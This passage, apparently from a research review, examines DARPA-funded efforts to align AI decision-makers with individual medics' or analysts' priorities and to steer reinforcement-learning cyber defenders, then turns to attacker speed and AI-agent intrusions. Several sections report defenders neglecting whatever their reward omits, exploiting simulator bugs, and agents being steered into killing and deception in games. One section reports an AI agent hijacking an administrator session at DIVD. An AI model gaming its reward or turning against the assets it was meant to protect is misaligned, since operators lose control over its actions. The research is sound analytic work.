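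An average of these scores can mislead. A medic who always takes a middle course and one who switches between extremes might both average 0.5. In an early internal test, comparisons based on a single number also produced alignment scores mostly between about 0.3 and 0.5, even for AI systems designed to match their targets perfectly.

The researchers therefore turn each person's scores into a curve. They place a small hump at each score and add the humps together, a technique called kernel density estimation. They do the same for the AI's choices and measure how far apart the two curves are, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

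JSD = ½ D(P, M) + ½ D(Q, M)

P is the person's distribution, Q is the AI's, and M is the average of the two. D(P, M) is the sum of P × log₂(P / M) over all possible scores. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all, so a lower divergence means better alignment.

In a simplified case with only two choices, a medic makes the choice that saves the most lives 80% of the time. An AI that does so 70% of the time has a divergence of about 0.01 from her, and one that does so 20% of the time has a divergence of about 0.28.

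Comparing the curves doesn't show whether the medic and the AI agree on particular cases. If each saves the most lives half the time, but in opposite cases, their divergence is zero even though they never make the same choice.

Good profiles also require many questions. Cohn and colleagues' preliminary analyses suggested 30 to 50 probes per person for each scenario, far more than their studies used. If a SOC wrote similar probes for its analysts and each probe took five minutes, forty would take more than three hours per person.

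### Do people trust an AI that shares their priorities?

DARPA funded Soar Technology's three studies, which had mixed results. In the first, ten people, including some medical professionals, worked through three scenarios. Their answers fell into distinct clusters, which suggested that the researchers could tell decision-making styles apart.

The second study tested the hypothesis. Thirty-two military medics, emergency doctors, nurses and paramedics made their own choices, then reviewed the choices of decision-makers tuned to different profiles and rated how far they trusted each one. They didn't know that the decision-makers were AI systems. Some used an LLM, which the paper doesn't name, and others adapted decisions from earlier cases. Alignment did not significantly predict trust for either attribute, saving the most lives or quality of life. Cohn and colleagues concluded that about 12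 probes per attribute were too few and that the scenarios had often left participants unsure how to apply their own strategies.

For the third study, the researchers shortened the scenarios and added a score for how badly each casualty was hurt. Alignment now predicted trust and delegation for saving the most lives, but the results for quality of life were still weak or inconsistent. They then stopped using experts' fixed scores for each answer and instead estimated a person's profile from how a separate group of people had answered the same probes. With the new scores, alignment predicted trust on both attributes.

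The new scoring may well be better, since it relies on how people actually choose. But the researchers developed it after the old scoring had failed on one attribute and applied it to the same data, so testing whether the link is real requires new participants.

CACI's evaluation team has tested a larger group of military staff. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a set of undated slides, report on 64 participants, drawn from a group that consisted mostly of combat medics. The team measured four attributes:

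- merit focus, or how far someone favours patients who weren't to blame for the situation
- affiliation focus, or how far someone favours patients from their own unit
- personal safety, or how far someone puts their own safety first in a dangerous situation
- search or stay, or how far someone prefers looking for more casualties to treating the current ones.

Participants then saw decisions from AI systems that were aligned with them, misaligned with them or not aligned with anyone in particular (the baseline). The slides mention tests with Mistral and DeepSeek models but don't give versions. The correlation between alignment and trust was 0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for several at once. Both correlations are statistically clear but weak, accounting for only about 5% of the variation in people's ratings.

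When participants had to choose between the aligned AI and the baseline, however, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time. This can be true despite the weak correlation, because some people give everyone high ratings and others give everyone low ones. That weakens a correlation but doesn't affect one person's choice between two AI systems. The forced choice didn't let participants say that they would rather make the decision themselves. The evaluation also isn't fully independent of the developers, since the slides list researchers from Kitware and BBN among the team.

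Even people with no medical knowledge may trust a decision-maker more when it agrees with them. In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, a pilot study funded by the US Army and DARPA, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) recruited 263 untrained civilians online. After making their own choices, participants reviewed a computer-based decision-maker that had made either the same choice or the opposite one in a similar case. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the choice was the same.

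This doesn't separate shared values from apparent competence. Someone who has just decided to treat a child first may think that anyone who disagrees is bad at the job. Smith and colleagues also conclude that explanations increase trust, mainly among people who already agree with the AI, but their figures give little support for either claim. The overall difference could easily be chance, and the estimated increase in trust was larger among people who disagreed.

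More evidence may come from a trial that Dstl, the UK's defence science laboratory, ran with DARPA's methods at two military bases in October 2025. Medics worked through scenarios on a computer and in virtual reality, then decided whether to delegate to a "medic" that was actually an aligned or misaligned AI. Dstl's March 2026 announcement, *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, describes the trial but gives no results.

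The British medics learned only after the exercise that the decision-maker was an AI, and Cohn and colleagues also hid this from their participants. Hiding it is a fair way to isolate the effect of shared priorities. But analysts in a SOC know when they are dealing with software, and may have strong opinions about it, so the effect could be larger or smaller for them.

### From medicine to cyber defence

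In 2022, DARPA planned for Phase 2 to cover larger medical emergencies. When Phase 2 began in April 2025, the programme was also moving into cybersecurity, where competing priorities include confidentiality, integrity and availability. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* gives the new goal as raising people's preference for aligned decision-makers over baseline systems from 60% to 85%.

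Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes the goal differently, as raising the share of human decisions delegated to AI from 60% to 85%. An analyst might prefer the aligned tool to the baseline in 85 of 100 cases but, given the option, delegate only 30 of those decisions. The programme would then meet the goal as Kitware first described it but fall far short of the later version. CACI's forced-choice test measures preference between two AI systems, so its 85% result with medics matches the first version.

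Neither figure can yet be applied to analysts. The published cyber result comes from a simulation in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, where Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) steered an automated defender towards confidentiality, integrity or availability. The simulation shows how the software behaves, but it would take a separate experiment to test whether analysts would delegate more to a defender that shared their priorities. That experiment would also need new probes, because a medic's views on who deserves treatment don't reveal how an analyst weighs a leaked salary file against a missed payday.

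### Picking the option nearest the target

Kitware's method for aligning an LLM with a person keeps the LLM from making the choice. The tool works as follows:

1. Someone sets a target, which is a number from 0 to 1 for each attribute.
2. The LLM receives the situation, the possible responses and the definition of one attribute, along with five similar cases that people have already scored.
3. It writes out its reasoning, then scores every response on that attribute. The tool repeats this for each attribute.
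4. Ordinary arithmetic picks the response whose scores are closest to the target.

"Closest" means the straight-line distance. With confidentiality and availability as the attributes, and c and a as a response's scores on them, the formula is

distance = √((c − target c)² + (a − target a)²).

In an invented example, an intruder may be using an employee's account on a server, and the defender can isolate the server, block the account or watch and wait. One expert wants strong confidentiality and can tolerate an outage, so her target is 0.8 for confidentiality and 0.3 for availability. A colleague who runs the service has a target of 0.4 for confidentiality and 0.8 for availability.

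| Response | Confidentiality, availability | Distance from (0.8, 0.3) | Distance from (0.4, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the server | 0.9, 0.1 | **0.22** | 0.86 |
| Block the account | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Watch | 0.2, 0.9 | 0.85 | **0.22** |

The tool isolates the server for the first expert and watches for her colleague, although the LLM's scores are the same for both.

If the SOC averaged their targets, it would get (0.6, 0.55), and the tool would block the account, which neither expert would have chosen. Blocking may be a sensible compromise, but if the intruder has a second account, blocking the first warns him without stopping him, and both experts might consider it the worst of the three responses.

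With this method, people can inspect the scores and argue about them. When priorities change, the tool can respond quickly by keeping the scores and recalculating only the distances. Adams and colleagues also argue that an LLM's own preferences have less influence when it scores options than when it chooses between them. However, scoring takes longer because each attribute needs a separate request to the LLM.

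A small change in one score can change the result. If the LLM scored watching 0.1 for confidentiality instead of 0.2, that option's distance from the colleague's target would grow from 0.22 to 0.32, and the tool would block the account for him too.

Straight-line distance is also an odd measure for security because it penalises options that exceed the target. Suppose the defender has a fourth option, moving the service to a clean server, which scores (0.95, 0.6). This beats isolation on both attributes, but it is farther from the first expert's target, at a distance of 0.34, so the tool would still isolate the server. The penalty makes sense for an attribute like affiliation focus, where a person may want only a moderate amount, but hardly anyone objects to extra availability that has no downside. A weighted sum of the scores would avoid the problem, because the new option would beat isolation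 with any positive weights. Kitware's design allows other formulas, and Adams and colleagues suggest weighting attributes as future work.

### How well does it work?

Adams and colleagues tested the method in 2025, with DARPA and US Air Force funding, on two public datasets unrelated to medicine or security. One contains chatbot replies to moral questions from an internet forum, labelled for six values such as care, loyalty and authority. The other, HelpSteer2, contains pairs of answers to requests, labelled for five qualities such as correctness and length. The tool had to pick the answer whose human labels were closest to a given target. Guessing would be right 50% of the time on HelpSteer2.

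The comparison method describes the target in the LLM's instructions and lets the LLM choose, much as Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) did for medical triage in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*. Both methods combined the results of five attempts.

| Dataset | LLM | Target in the instructions | Nearest option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral questions | Llama 3.2 3B | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Moral questions | Llama 3.3 70B | 54.8% | 58.9% |
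| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3.2 3B | 52.0% | 59.0% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 68.4% |

Kitware's method was better every time, but only the last result was well above chance. With a single attempt and every possible target, the small models were 55% to 56% accurate. Accuracy tended to fall as the target included more attributes, which is a problem for cyber defence, where at least three aims compete.

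Current models would probably do better, but the LLM may not be the main limit. On the moral questions, a model more than twenty times the size scored less than one percentage point higher. Three online workers labelled each answer, and if their labels were inconsistent, even a perfect method could not match them reliably.

The method did better in medical triage. *Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage* (Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues, 2025) reports an average alignment score 31% higher than that of an LLM choosing without a target. The poster doesn't name the LLM. The score is 1 minus the gap between the target and the average attribute value of the AI's choices, so an AI could match a target of 0.5 by making extreme choices in opposite directions.

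### Sharing an analyst's priorities and her mistakes

An aligned tool can follow someone's priorities perfectly and still choose badly. *ALIGN* (2025) describes a case in which a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief are both injured, the thief more seriously. The unaligned LLM treated the thief first because the thief's injuries were worse. The LLM told to value moral desert treated the other person first, on the grounds that they had more "moral merit". That choice follows the priority the LLM was given, but it may not be the choice a medic should make.

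In a security operations centre (SOC), an analyst can also make a choice that is wrong by her own standards because she doesn't know all the facts. If she values availability, she may accept the tool's recommendation to keep watching a server, unaware that an intruder is copying the salary file. She would have isolated the server had she known. The tool would still get a high alignment score, even if it had wrongly estimated the chance of theft.

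DARPA treats alignment as an addition to competence. It says the programme concerns decisions on which experts often disagree, not training an AI to perform competently where there is a clear right answer. This separation is reasonable for a research programme but harder to maintain in a SOC. An analyst deciding what to do about the file server has to judge both whether there is an intruder and how much an outage matters, but she sees only one recommendation.

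### Does more delegation mean better decisions?

Suppose one tool misses 2% of attacks but has priorities unfamiliar to the analyst, while another misses 10% but shares her priorities. If she sees only how the tools handle cases with no right answer, she may well delegate to the second. This would count as a success under the programme's trust ratings, although the first tool might protect her company better.

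According to the review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, clinicians who trusted AI more were consistently more likely to accept its recommendations. Their performance fell substantially when the AI was wrong, and they often couldn't tell good recommendations from bad ones. If aligning a tool with an analyst increases her trust but not the tool's accuracy, it could increase automation bias. She also loses a useful second opinion if the tool has learned to decide as she does.

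The programme's researchers recognise part of this problem. Turek describes the alignment score as a way to establish "appropriate trust", and Smith and colleagues call for tests under real time pressure and longer studies of how trust changes after an aligned AI makes errors. In 2023 DARPA expected the technology to support both fully automated systems and semi-automated ones that people could override. However, Kitware describes the aim of Phase 2 as "human-off-the-loop delegation", which would leave nobody to override a bad decision in time.

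A better test would mix cases that have known answers with the disputed ones, and have the aligned tool get some of the known answers wrong. Researchers could then see whether people delegate less when the tool is unreliable or only when it disagrees with them.

### The analyst's priorities or the organisation's?

In an example from the poster by Adams and colleagues, an army medic has two patients, a soldier from the medic's own unit and an enemy fighter. The rules of engagement require neutral treatment of American and non-American casualties. The unaligned LLM cites the rules and treats the enemy fighter. The LLM aligned to a target of 90 out of 100 for ingroup bias treats the soldier because of his closer affiliation. This choice follows the target, but it apparently puts personal loyalty ahead of rules that had already settled the question.

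Cohn and colleagues accept that personalisation has such risks. An AI aligned with one person may depart from professional standards, which makes it harder to say who is accountable, and it may amplify biases, for instance against patients with severe disabilities. They argue that an aligned system should complement official doctrine and never override it. For a SOC, that would mean removing forbidden responses before the tool calculates any distances. If company policy prohibits isolating the payroll server on payday, the tool shouldn't list that option, however close it is to the analyst's target.

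Doctrine leaves many choices open, and a company has good reasons to want those choices made consistently. If the tool follows whoever is on duty, it might isolate a server at 3 p.m. and leave the same server running at 11 p.m. on the same evidence. Customers and anyone reviewing the decisions afterwards would find that hard to understand. For a SOC that sells its services, the analyst's own priorities may not be relevant at all, because she might protect a hospital and a law firm on the same shift, and each client should get a response that suits its needs.

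The case for individual alignment is stronger where a person will have to answer for the decision and has knowledge that no policy covers. Individual alignment could also make a tool more useful to someone who would otherwise reject most of its recommendations. Dstl's announcement also raises the possibility of using one experienced medic's priorities to guide less experienced practitioners. A SOC could do the same with a senior analyst's priorities, but it would first have to decide that they were the right ones. The programme also allows for alignment with groups. DARPA's *In the Moment* refers to aligning algorithms with "groups or individual humans", and Cohn and colleagues list alignment within teams as a subject for future research.

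A SOC doesn't always have to choose a single target in advance. Because Kitware's method can reuse the LLM's scores, the tool could calculate the nearest response for the security team, the service owner and the client separately. If all three targets lead to the same response, the analyst can act on it. If they don't, the tool could show her which response each party would prefer and why. McVay and colleagues list a similar idea as a possible direction for research, which is to help decision-makers understand the trade-offs between courses of action. But an attack at 3 a.m. leaves little time to consult anyone, so the organisation would still need to decide beforehand whose target applies when the others can't be reached.

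## Can an automated defender follow an operator's priorities?

Once an organisation has decided whose priorities count, its defence software has to act on them, perhaps hundreds of times during one attack. Most research on defenders that make this many decisions uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). In a 2026 paper, Mujtaba and colleagues at Kitware tested a way to add priorities to such a defender after its training. DARPA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory funded the work.

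### Learning to defend a simulated factory

A reinforcement learning agent repeatedly receives an observation, picks an action and gets a numerical reward. Its policy gives each possible action a probability based on what the agent has observed. Training makes an action more likely if it led to more reward over the rest of the game than the agent predicted. Kitware's defenders are small neural networks, not LLMs, trained with a common method called proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

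They learned in a version of CAGE Challenge 2, a public contest that has become a standard test. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023), from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, describes the original. The contest runs in a simulator called CybORG, where a defender protects a small network that keeps a factory running. The attacker starts with full control of one user's computer. From there it must find other machines, break into them, take full control and disrupt the operational server, which the factory depends on.

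The defender chooses one of 145 actions each turn. It can analyse a machine for signs of an intruder or set up a decoy service. A decoy takes one turn to set up and usually wastes at least two of the attacker's. "Remove" ends an intrusion only if the attacker hasn't yet gained full control of the machine. "Restore" always works but interrupts whatever the machine was doing. The defender never sees the attacker's position directly, only signs such as scans and suspicious activity, and it can miss a break-in.

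After every turn the defender receives

reward = −0.1 × (user computers lost) − 1 × (servers lost) − 1 if it restored a machine − 10 if the attacker disrupted the operational server.

The computer the attacker starts on doesn't count, so a perfect score is zero. The best entries in the contest lost roughly 11 to 17 points in 100 turns, depending on the attacker.

### Why three servers went undefended

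*Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Cadet, Boboila and colleagues, 2025), another DARPA-funded study, added a payroll system to this kind of network. Staff log in through an authentication server, submit their hours on a web server and fetch payslips from a database. An attack on the database threatens confidentiality and availability, one on the web server threatens integrity and availability, and one on the authentication server threatens all three.

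Kitware adopted these three servers and let the attacker hit them, but left them out of the reward. Restoring the operational server loses the defender 1 point and can prevent a loss of 10 points a turn. Restoring the database prevents no loss and uses up a turn. A defender that maximises this reward should therefore leave the database to the attacker, and Kitware's defender did so. It kept the operational server fairly safe, but the attacker did as much harm to the payroll servers as it did against a defender that only watched.

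The researchers created this gap deliberately to study a conflict between the reward and the operator's priorities. The result shows that a defender can neglect anything its reward leaves out, even after often seeing it attacked. In training, the attacker targeted the payroll servers about half the time. The result doesn't show that reinforcement learning tends to neglect payroll servers.

### Mixing two policies

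Kitware's remedy leaves the trained policy alone and combines it with a second one, the alignment policy:

final policy = (1 − α) × reward policy + α × alignment policy

An operator can set α anywhere from 0 (follow the reward) to 1 (follow the operator's priorities) without retraining the defender. Researchers call this policy shaping.

To build the alignment policy, the software scores how much each action would help with confidentiality, integrity or availability in the next step. It then measures the straight-line distance between those scores and a target, as Kitware's tool for LLMs does. But where that tool always picks the nearest option, this one gives every action a probability:

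alignment probability = e^(−distance) / (sum of e^(−distance) over all actions)

Suppose the operator cares about confidentiality, an intruder is on the database, and the defender has three possible actions. Restoring the database meets the target, so its distance is 0, while the other two actions each have a distance of 1. Since e⁰ is 1 and e⁻¹ is about 0.37, the alignment policy restores the database with probability 1 / (1 + 0.37 + 0.37), or about 0.58.

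| Action | Reward policy | Distance from target | Alignment policy | Mixed policy, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the database | 0.10 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Analyse a host | 0.20 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Restore the operational server | 0.70 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.46 |

When α is 0.5, the two policies have equal weight, but the reward policy has more influence because its preference is much stronger than the alignment policy's. The operational server therefore still comes first, and the database overtakes it only when α is above about 0.62.

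If the defender draws its actions at random from these probabilities, raising α changes its behaviour gradually. If it always takes the most likely action, its behaviour changes abruptly when α reaches 0.62. In Kitware's tests, the share of actions that served the priority rose almost in a straight line with α, which suggests that the defender draws its actions at random.

### Two alternatives to a fixed mixture

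With a fixed α, the defender spends effort on the payroll servers even when nobody is attacking them. Kitware's adaptive version sets α to 1 when the defender's latest observation shows a hit on any server that matters to the chosen priority, and to 0 otherwise. The defender therefore pursues the reward until the attacker hits a priority server, protects that server, and then returns to pursuing the reward.

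The other alternative is to change the reward and train again. Kitware added a bonus for each action that helped with the chosen priority:

new reward = ordinary reward + λ × bonus

where the bonus is 1 or 0 and λ sets its size. The bonus makes the priority part of what the defender learns, so the defender can discover how to stop an attacker several steps before the database is in danger. The drawback is that a change of priorities requires a new round of training.

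### What happened on small and large networks

The researchers tested all of these on networks of 16, 31, 46 and 61 machines. For each method, they trained five defenders with different random seeds and played 100 games with each defender. The table shows results for the confidentiality priority against an attacker that wanders through the network looking for payroll servers.

The alignment score is the share of turns in which the defender chose an action that served the priority. Harm measures successful hits on the payroll servers, weighted by importance, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst possible). Rewards on the two networks aren't comparable, because games on the larger one last 500 turns instead of 200.

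| Network | Defender | Alignment score | Reward | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 machines | Only watches | 0.00 | −3,199 | 0.61 |
| 16 machines | Reward policy alone | 0.00 | −588 | 0.61 |
| 16 machines | Fixed α = 0.5 | 0.53 | −991 | 0.29 |
| 16 machines | Fixed α = 1 | 1.00 | −3,648 | 0.27 |
| 16 machines | Adaptive | 0.52 | −970 | 0.28 |
| 16 machines | Bonus in training, λ = 3 | 0.90 | −723 | 0.27 |
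| 61 machines | Only watches | 0.00 | −9,248 | 0.63 |
| 61 machines | Reward policy alone | 0.00 | −2,358 | 0.61 |
| 61 machines | Fixed α = 0.5 | 0.50 | −4,560 | 0.31 |
| 61 machines | Fixed α = 1 | 1.00 | −16,992 | 0.31 |
| 61 machines | Adaptive | 0.52 | −4,332 | 0.32 |
| 61 machines | Bonus in training, λ = 3 | 0.06 | −4,028 | 0.35 |

With α at 1, the alignment score was about 1.0 on every network, but the defender earned less reward than one that did nothing. It spent all its turns on the payroll servers and left the factory undefended. Lowering α to 0.5 kept nearly all the protection and avoided most of the loss.

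On the smallest network, training with a bonus worked best. Its alignment score averaged about 0.91 across the three priorities, and it gave up much less reward than the mixed policies. The score fell sharply on larger networks, and at 61 machines it was 0.06 for confidentiality, 0.21 for integrity and zero for availability. Mujtaba and colleagues suggest that the bonus becomes too rare or too diluted to learn from when the defender has 673 possible actions instead of 178. The mixed policies don't have to learn the priority, because someone has already specified which servers matter and which actions help them, so they avoid this problem.

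The mixture lets an operator change priorities without retraining. A company that adds a subnet might still have to retrain, because Kitware trained a new reward policy for each size of network. On a small network, a SOC could get the same flexibility over priorities by training one defender for each priority in advance and switching between them.

### Counting actions instead of harm

The alignment score is a weak test of the method. The reward policy alone scores 0 and the alignment policy alone scores 1, so a defender that follows each half the time will score about 0.5 almost automatically. A result of about 0.51 at α = 0.5 therefore mostly reflects the setting the researchers chose.

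For confidentiality, training with a bonus also worked better on larger networks than its score suggests. The score fell from 0.90 to 0.06 as the network grew, but harm rose only from 0.27 to 0.35, still far below the reward policy's 0.61. The trained defender was apparently protecting the servers in ways the score doesn't measure. For availability, the fall in the score did reflect a loss of protection, and harm at 61 machines was 0.61, about the same as without a bonus.

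Integrity shows the opposite mismatch. At 61 machines and α = 1, the defender chose an approved action every time, and harm was again 0.61, the same as with no alignment. The weights explain this. Mujtaba and colleagues gave confidentiality a weight of 0.6 and the other two aims 0.2 each, so one hit counts as follows:

- authentication server: 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.0
- database: 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8
- web server: 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4.

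A defender told to protect integrity guards the authentication and web servers but not the database, while one told to protect confidentiality leaves out the web server. The remaining harm is about twice as large in the first case (0.61 compared with 0.31), as one would expect if the attacker moved to whichever server was left unguarded. The integrity defender may have followed its instructions, but the overall harm was no lower.

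### Is the adaptive switch worth having?

Mujtaba and colleagues report an alignment score of about 0.52 for the adaptive defender, barely above the 0.51 for a fixed mixture with α = 0.5. A high score isn't the goal for this defender, because it takes approved actions only after the attacker reaches a payroll server. If the attacker never reached one, the score would be close to zero. A score of 0.52 implies that the defender was switched to approved actions for about half the game.

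The harm figures support the adaptive switch more strongly. When the attacker knew the network and went straight for the confidentiality servers, a kind of attack none of the defenders had met in training, harm was 0.28 with α fixed at 0.5 and 0.17 with the adaptive switch. Fixing α at 1 reduced harm to 0.16, but the reward was −3,383 instead of −368. The adaptive defender took about as many protective actions as the defender with α fixed at 0.5, but took them when they were needed. It also gave up almost no reward when the attacker ignored the payroll servers, scoring −731 compared with −729 for the reward policy alone.

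Training with a bonus did even better in that test, with harm of 0.01 and a reward of −375. This is probably because the trained defender had learned to interrupt the attack early, while the alignment policy looks only one step ahead and the adaptive switch responds only after damage occurs.

Because of that wait, a rule that reacts only after a hit suits availability much better than confidentiality. If an attacker knocks the web server offline and the defender restores it a turn later, the company has had a short outage, but restoring a database a turn after someone copies the salary file doesn't make the salaries secret again. The harm measure counts both as one hit lasting one turn. The researchers propose raising α at early signs of compromise instead of waiting for a hit, but that would bring back false alarms, since many early signs turn out to be harmless.

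### Whose priorities did it follow?

Kitware's researchers chose the targets, the weights and the list of servers that serve each aim, and no operator took part in the experiment. The researchers credit the weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 to Cadet and colleagues, but that group's published tests used either equal weights or a weight of 0.8 for availability. Cadet and colleagues intended network operators to choose the weights, and different choices would change which defender looks best.

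Each defender also pursued a single aim as far as it could. The two experts in the earlier example each had targets for both confidentiality and availability, so they would need a defender that balances several aims. Mujtaba and colleagues leave that to future work.

In this simulation the aims barely conflict. Availability depends on all three payroll servers, so a defender that protects availability protects everything, and the operator's choice of priority is in effect a choice of how many servers to defend. On the smallest network, the availability defender reduced harm to 0.09, compared with 0.27 for the confidentiality defender, even though confidentiality carries 60% of the weight. An operator who cared mainly about confidentiality would have done better to ask for availability, if she could accept a larger loss of reward.

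In a real SOC, the hard choice is often whether to take a server offline to protect its data. CAGE 2 has no action for isolating a machine. Restoring a machine interrupts service, but the harm measure counts only what the attacker does, so a defender could repeatedly interrupt the payroll service without affecting its availability result.

*Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (Tholl, Rivest and colleagues, 2025) extended CAGE 2 to let the defender isolate machines. The defender loses 0.2 points for isolating a user's computer and 0.5 for isolating an operational machine. Any intruder on the machine is still there when it reconnects. PPO agents could still learn to defend the network. Repeating Kitware's experiment in this version, with outages counted as harm, would test whether policy shaping can handle a real conflict between confidentiality and availability.

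The method can steer an agent towards bad priorities as well as good ones. Before applying it to cyber defence, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) used it in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* to steer agents in text adventure games away from acts such as killing and deception. It reduced these acts, but with α at 1 the agents won only about 12% of the available points, no more than an agent choosing at random. The team then took agents that had learned to behave well and used the same method to make them behave badly. In a SOC, anyone who could change α or the target could turn the defender away from the servers it should protect, so those settings also need protection.

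### How the reward changes a defender's habits

Policy shaping starts from a trained defender, so the habits that defender learned from its original reward still matter. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) of the Alan Turing Institute studied how different rewards produce different habits. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and Dstl funded the study.

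Most simulators use a dense reward, which scores many things on every turn, as the CAGE 2 formula does. Someone has to decide, for example, that losing a server is ten times as bad as losing a user's computer and as bad as restoring a machine. Bates and colleagues compared dense rewards with sparse ones, which score only one or two outcomes. One sparse reward gives the defender a point for each turn in which the attacker hasn't spread beyond where it started. Another subtracts a point whenever the attacker disrupts the operational server and otherwise gives nothing.

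These are the averages per 100-turn game in a corrected version of CAGE 2, against an attacker that takes the shortest route to the operational server:

| | Standard reward | Point for a clean network | Penalty for disruption only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.03 | 0.28 | 4.93 |
| Attacker's full control of the operational server | 8.1 | 0.3 | 11.6 |
| Attacker's full control of other servers | 21.8 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
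| Attacker's full control of user computers | 4.2 | 20.6 | 1.1 |
| Machines restored | 85.6 | 66.3 | 28.6 |

The defender with the standard reward often let the attacker take over servers, then stopped it just before it could do the damage that carries a 10-point penalty. The defender rewarded for a clean network mostly kept the attacker among the users' computers. It also restored machines less often, although its reward did not penalise restoring.

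Bates and colleagues consider the second defender better aligned with security goals, because user computers give an attacker the least power. That is reasonable if the servers hold secrets, but a manager who cares only about keeping the factory running would prefer the standard reward, because the attacker disrupted the factory about nine times as often against the second defender. The worst 5% of games were worse with the clean-network reward too, with 3.1 machines compromised per turn compared with 2.0. The paper concludes that sparse rewards lower the risk of bad outcomes, which holds in its simpler simulator but not for this reward in CAGE 2.

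The last column shows the risk of defining a reward only by the outcome to avoid. That defender's only goal was to prevent disruption, yet it allowed far more disruption than the others. As a defender improves, it incurs the penalty less often and so has less to learn from. Kitware's bonus may have failed on large networks for a related reason. A fairer test of training with priorities would reward the defender for every turn in which the priority servers stay clean. They are clean when the game starts, so the defender would earn the reward from the first turn.

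### Turns, bugs and scripted attackers

In these simulators, the defender and the attacker take turns. If the attacker takes over a machine and the defender restores it within the same turn, a score calculated at the end of the turn shows no intrusion. Bates and colleagues therefore count the largest number of compromised machines at any point during a turn.

They also varied who moves first. In the simpler simulator, on networks of 2 to 50 machines, the best reward kept the average number of compromised machines below one when the order was fixed. The average was 4.5 when the order was random and the attacker could sometimes move twice in a row. Real attackers don't wait for their turn. Random order would probably reduce the performance of a defender like Kitware's adaptive one more than most, because it needs a turn to notice a hit before it responds.

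*CybORG++* (2024) reports further problems in the original CAGE 2 software. Some of the defender's actions didn't work as intended, only certain kinds of break-in reliably affected the reward, and on some machines the defender often couldn't see an intrusion. A defender trained in this software could have learned to work around bugs that real networks don't have.

Kitware's attackers follow fixed scripts, so they never exploit the defender's habit of rushing to the database after a hit by using one attack to draw it away from another. An attacker that did so might easily succeed against the adaptive switch, because a single hit on a payroll server takes all the defender's attention off the factory until the server has recovered. Tholl and colleagues state that nobody uses agents trained in CybORG to defend real networks.

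## When may AI act without waiting for approval?

Kitware's defenders acted on every turn without asking anyone, which is harmless in a simulator. In a working SOC, someone has to decide which actions software may take before a person reviews the case. But waiting for a person can also cause harm, as a Dutch volunteer organisation found in September 2026.

The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD) looks for software flaws and warns the people affected. On the evening of 21 September, an attacker got into its helpdesk system through two flaws not yet publicly known. According to WATTBA's *AI-agent kaapte binnen 1,3 seconde een beheerderssessie bij DIVD* (2026), an AI agent took over an administrator's session within 1.3 seconds of login. The agent was ARTEX, a freely available security-testing program that can run on different AI models. Nobody knows which model the attacker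 chose. The agent wrote 990 scripts during the intrusion, and the attacker took almost 49,000 email addresses. DIVD's monitoring raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the organisation took 19 hours to respond and another nine to shut the attacker out.

No approval process could have stopped a takeover that took 1.3 seconds, but the 19-hour delay was avoidable. If software had cut off the helpdesk server at the first alarm, the attacker would probably have got much less, and an overnight helpdesk outage does little harm. Having a person approve the same step within half an hour would have helped almost as much. Columbus (2026) reports in *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete* that DIVD's team drew up a containment plan during the 19 hours and that its volunteers had to assemble in person for the effort. At least some of the delay therefore came from organising a response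 rather than waiting for permission.

### How fast do attackers move?

Most published figures on attackers' speed come from companies that sell faster defences. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to get from the first computer they controlled to a second, compared with almost two hours in its 2018 report. The fastest took 27 seconds. In another intrusion, data began leaving the network within four minutes.

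AI agents increase the volume of attackers' commands as well as the speed of attacks. A CrowdStrike executive told Columbus that a human attacker issues dozens of commands an hour and an AI agent about 1,500. At that rate, an agent can issue 250 commands during a ten-minute wait for approval. In July 2026 an Amazon decoy system recorded an AI agent completing a whole attack in under 13 minutes. The Dutch government's cybersecurity centre, which has no product to sell, had a similar result. YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026) reports that ARTEX took over an outdated server in the centre's laboratory in 35 minutes, at a cost of €2.

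Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to a second group, such as a ransomware gang. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The time fell partly because the first group now often installs the second group's malware during the break-in. Google Cloud, which owns the investigating company, Mandiant, concludes that the faster hand-off makes "human-speed triage obsolete". But the 22 seconds measure only how soon the second group has access, and it may not do any damage until much later. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* adds that only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations involved a hand-off.

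Many intrusions are also slow. Kutscher reports that the median intruder in 2025 went undetected for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Rapid7, another security company, finds that people still drive most of the attacks it tracks and that attackers have been slow to adopt AI agents. Faster approval wouldn't help against an intruder nobody has noticed, but it matters when an alarm sounds during the attack, as happened at DIVD.

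### Booker and Musman's case for acting first

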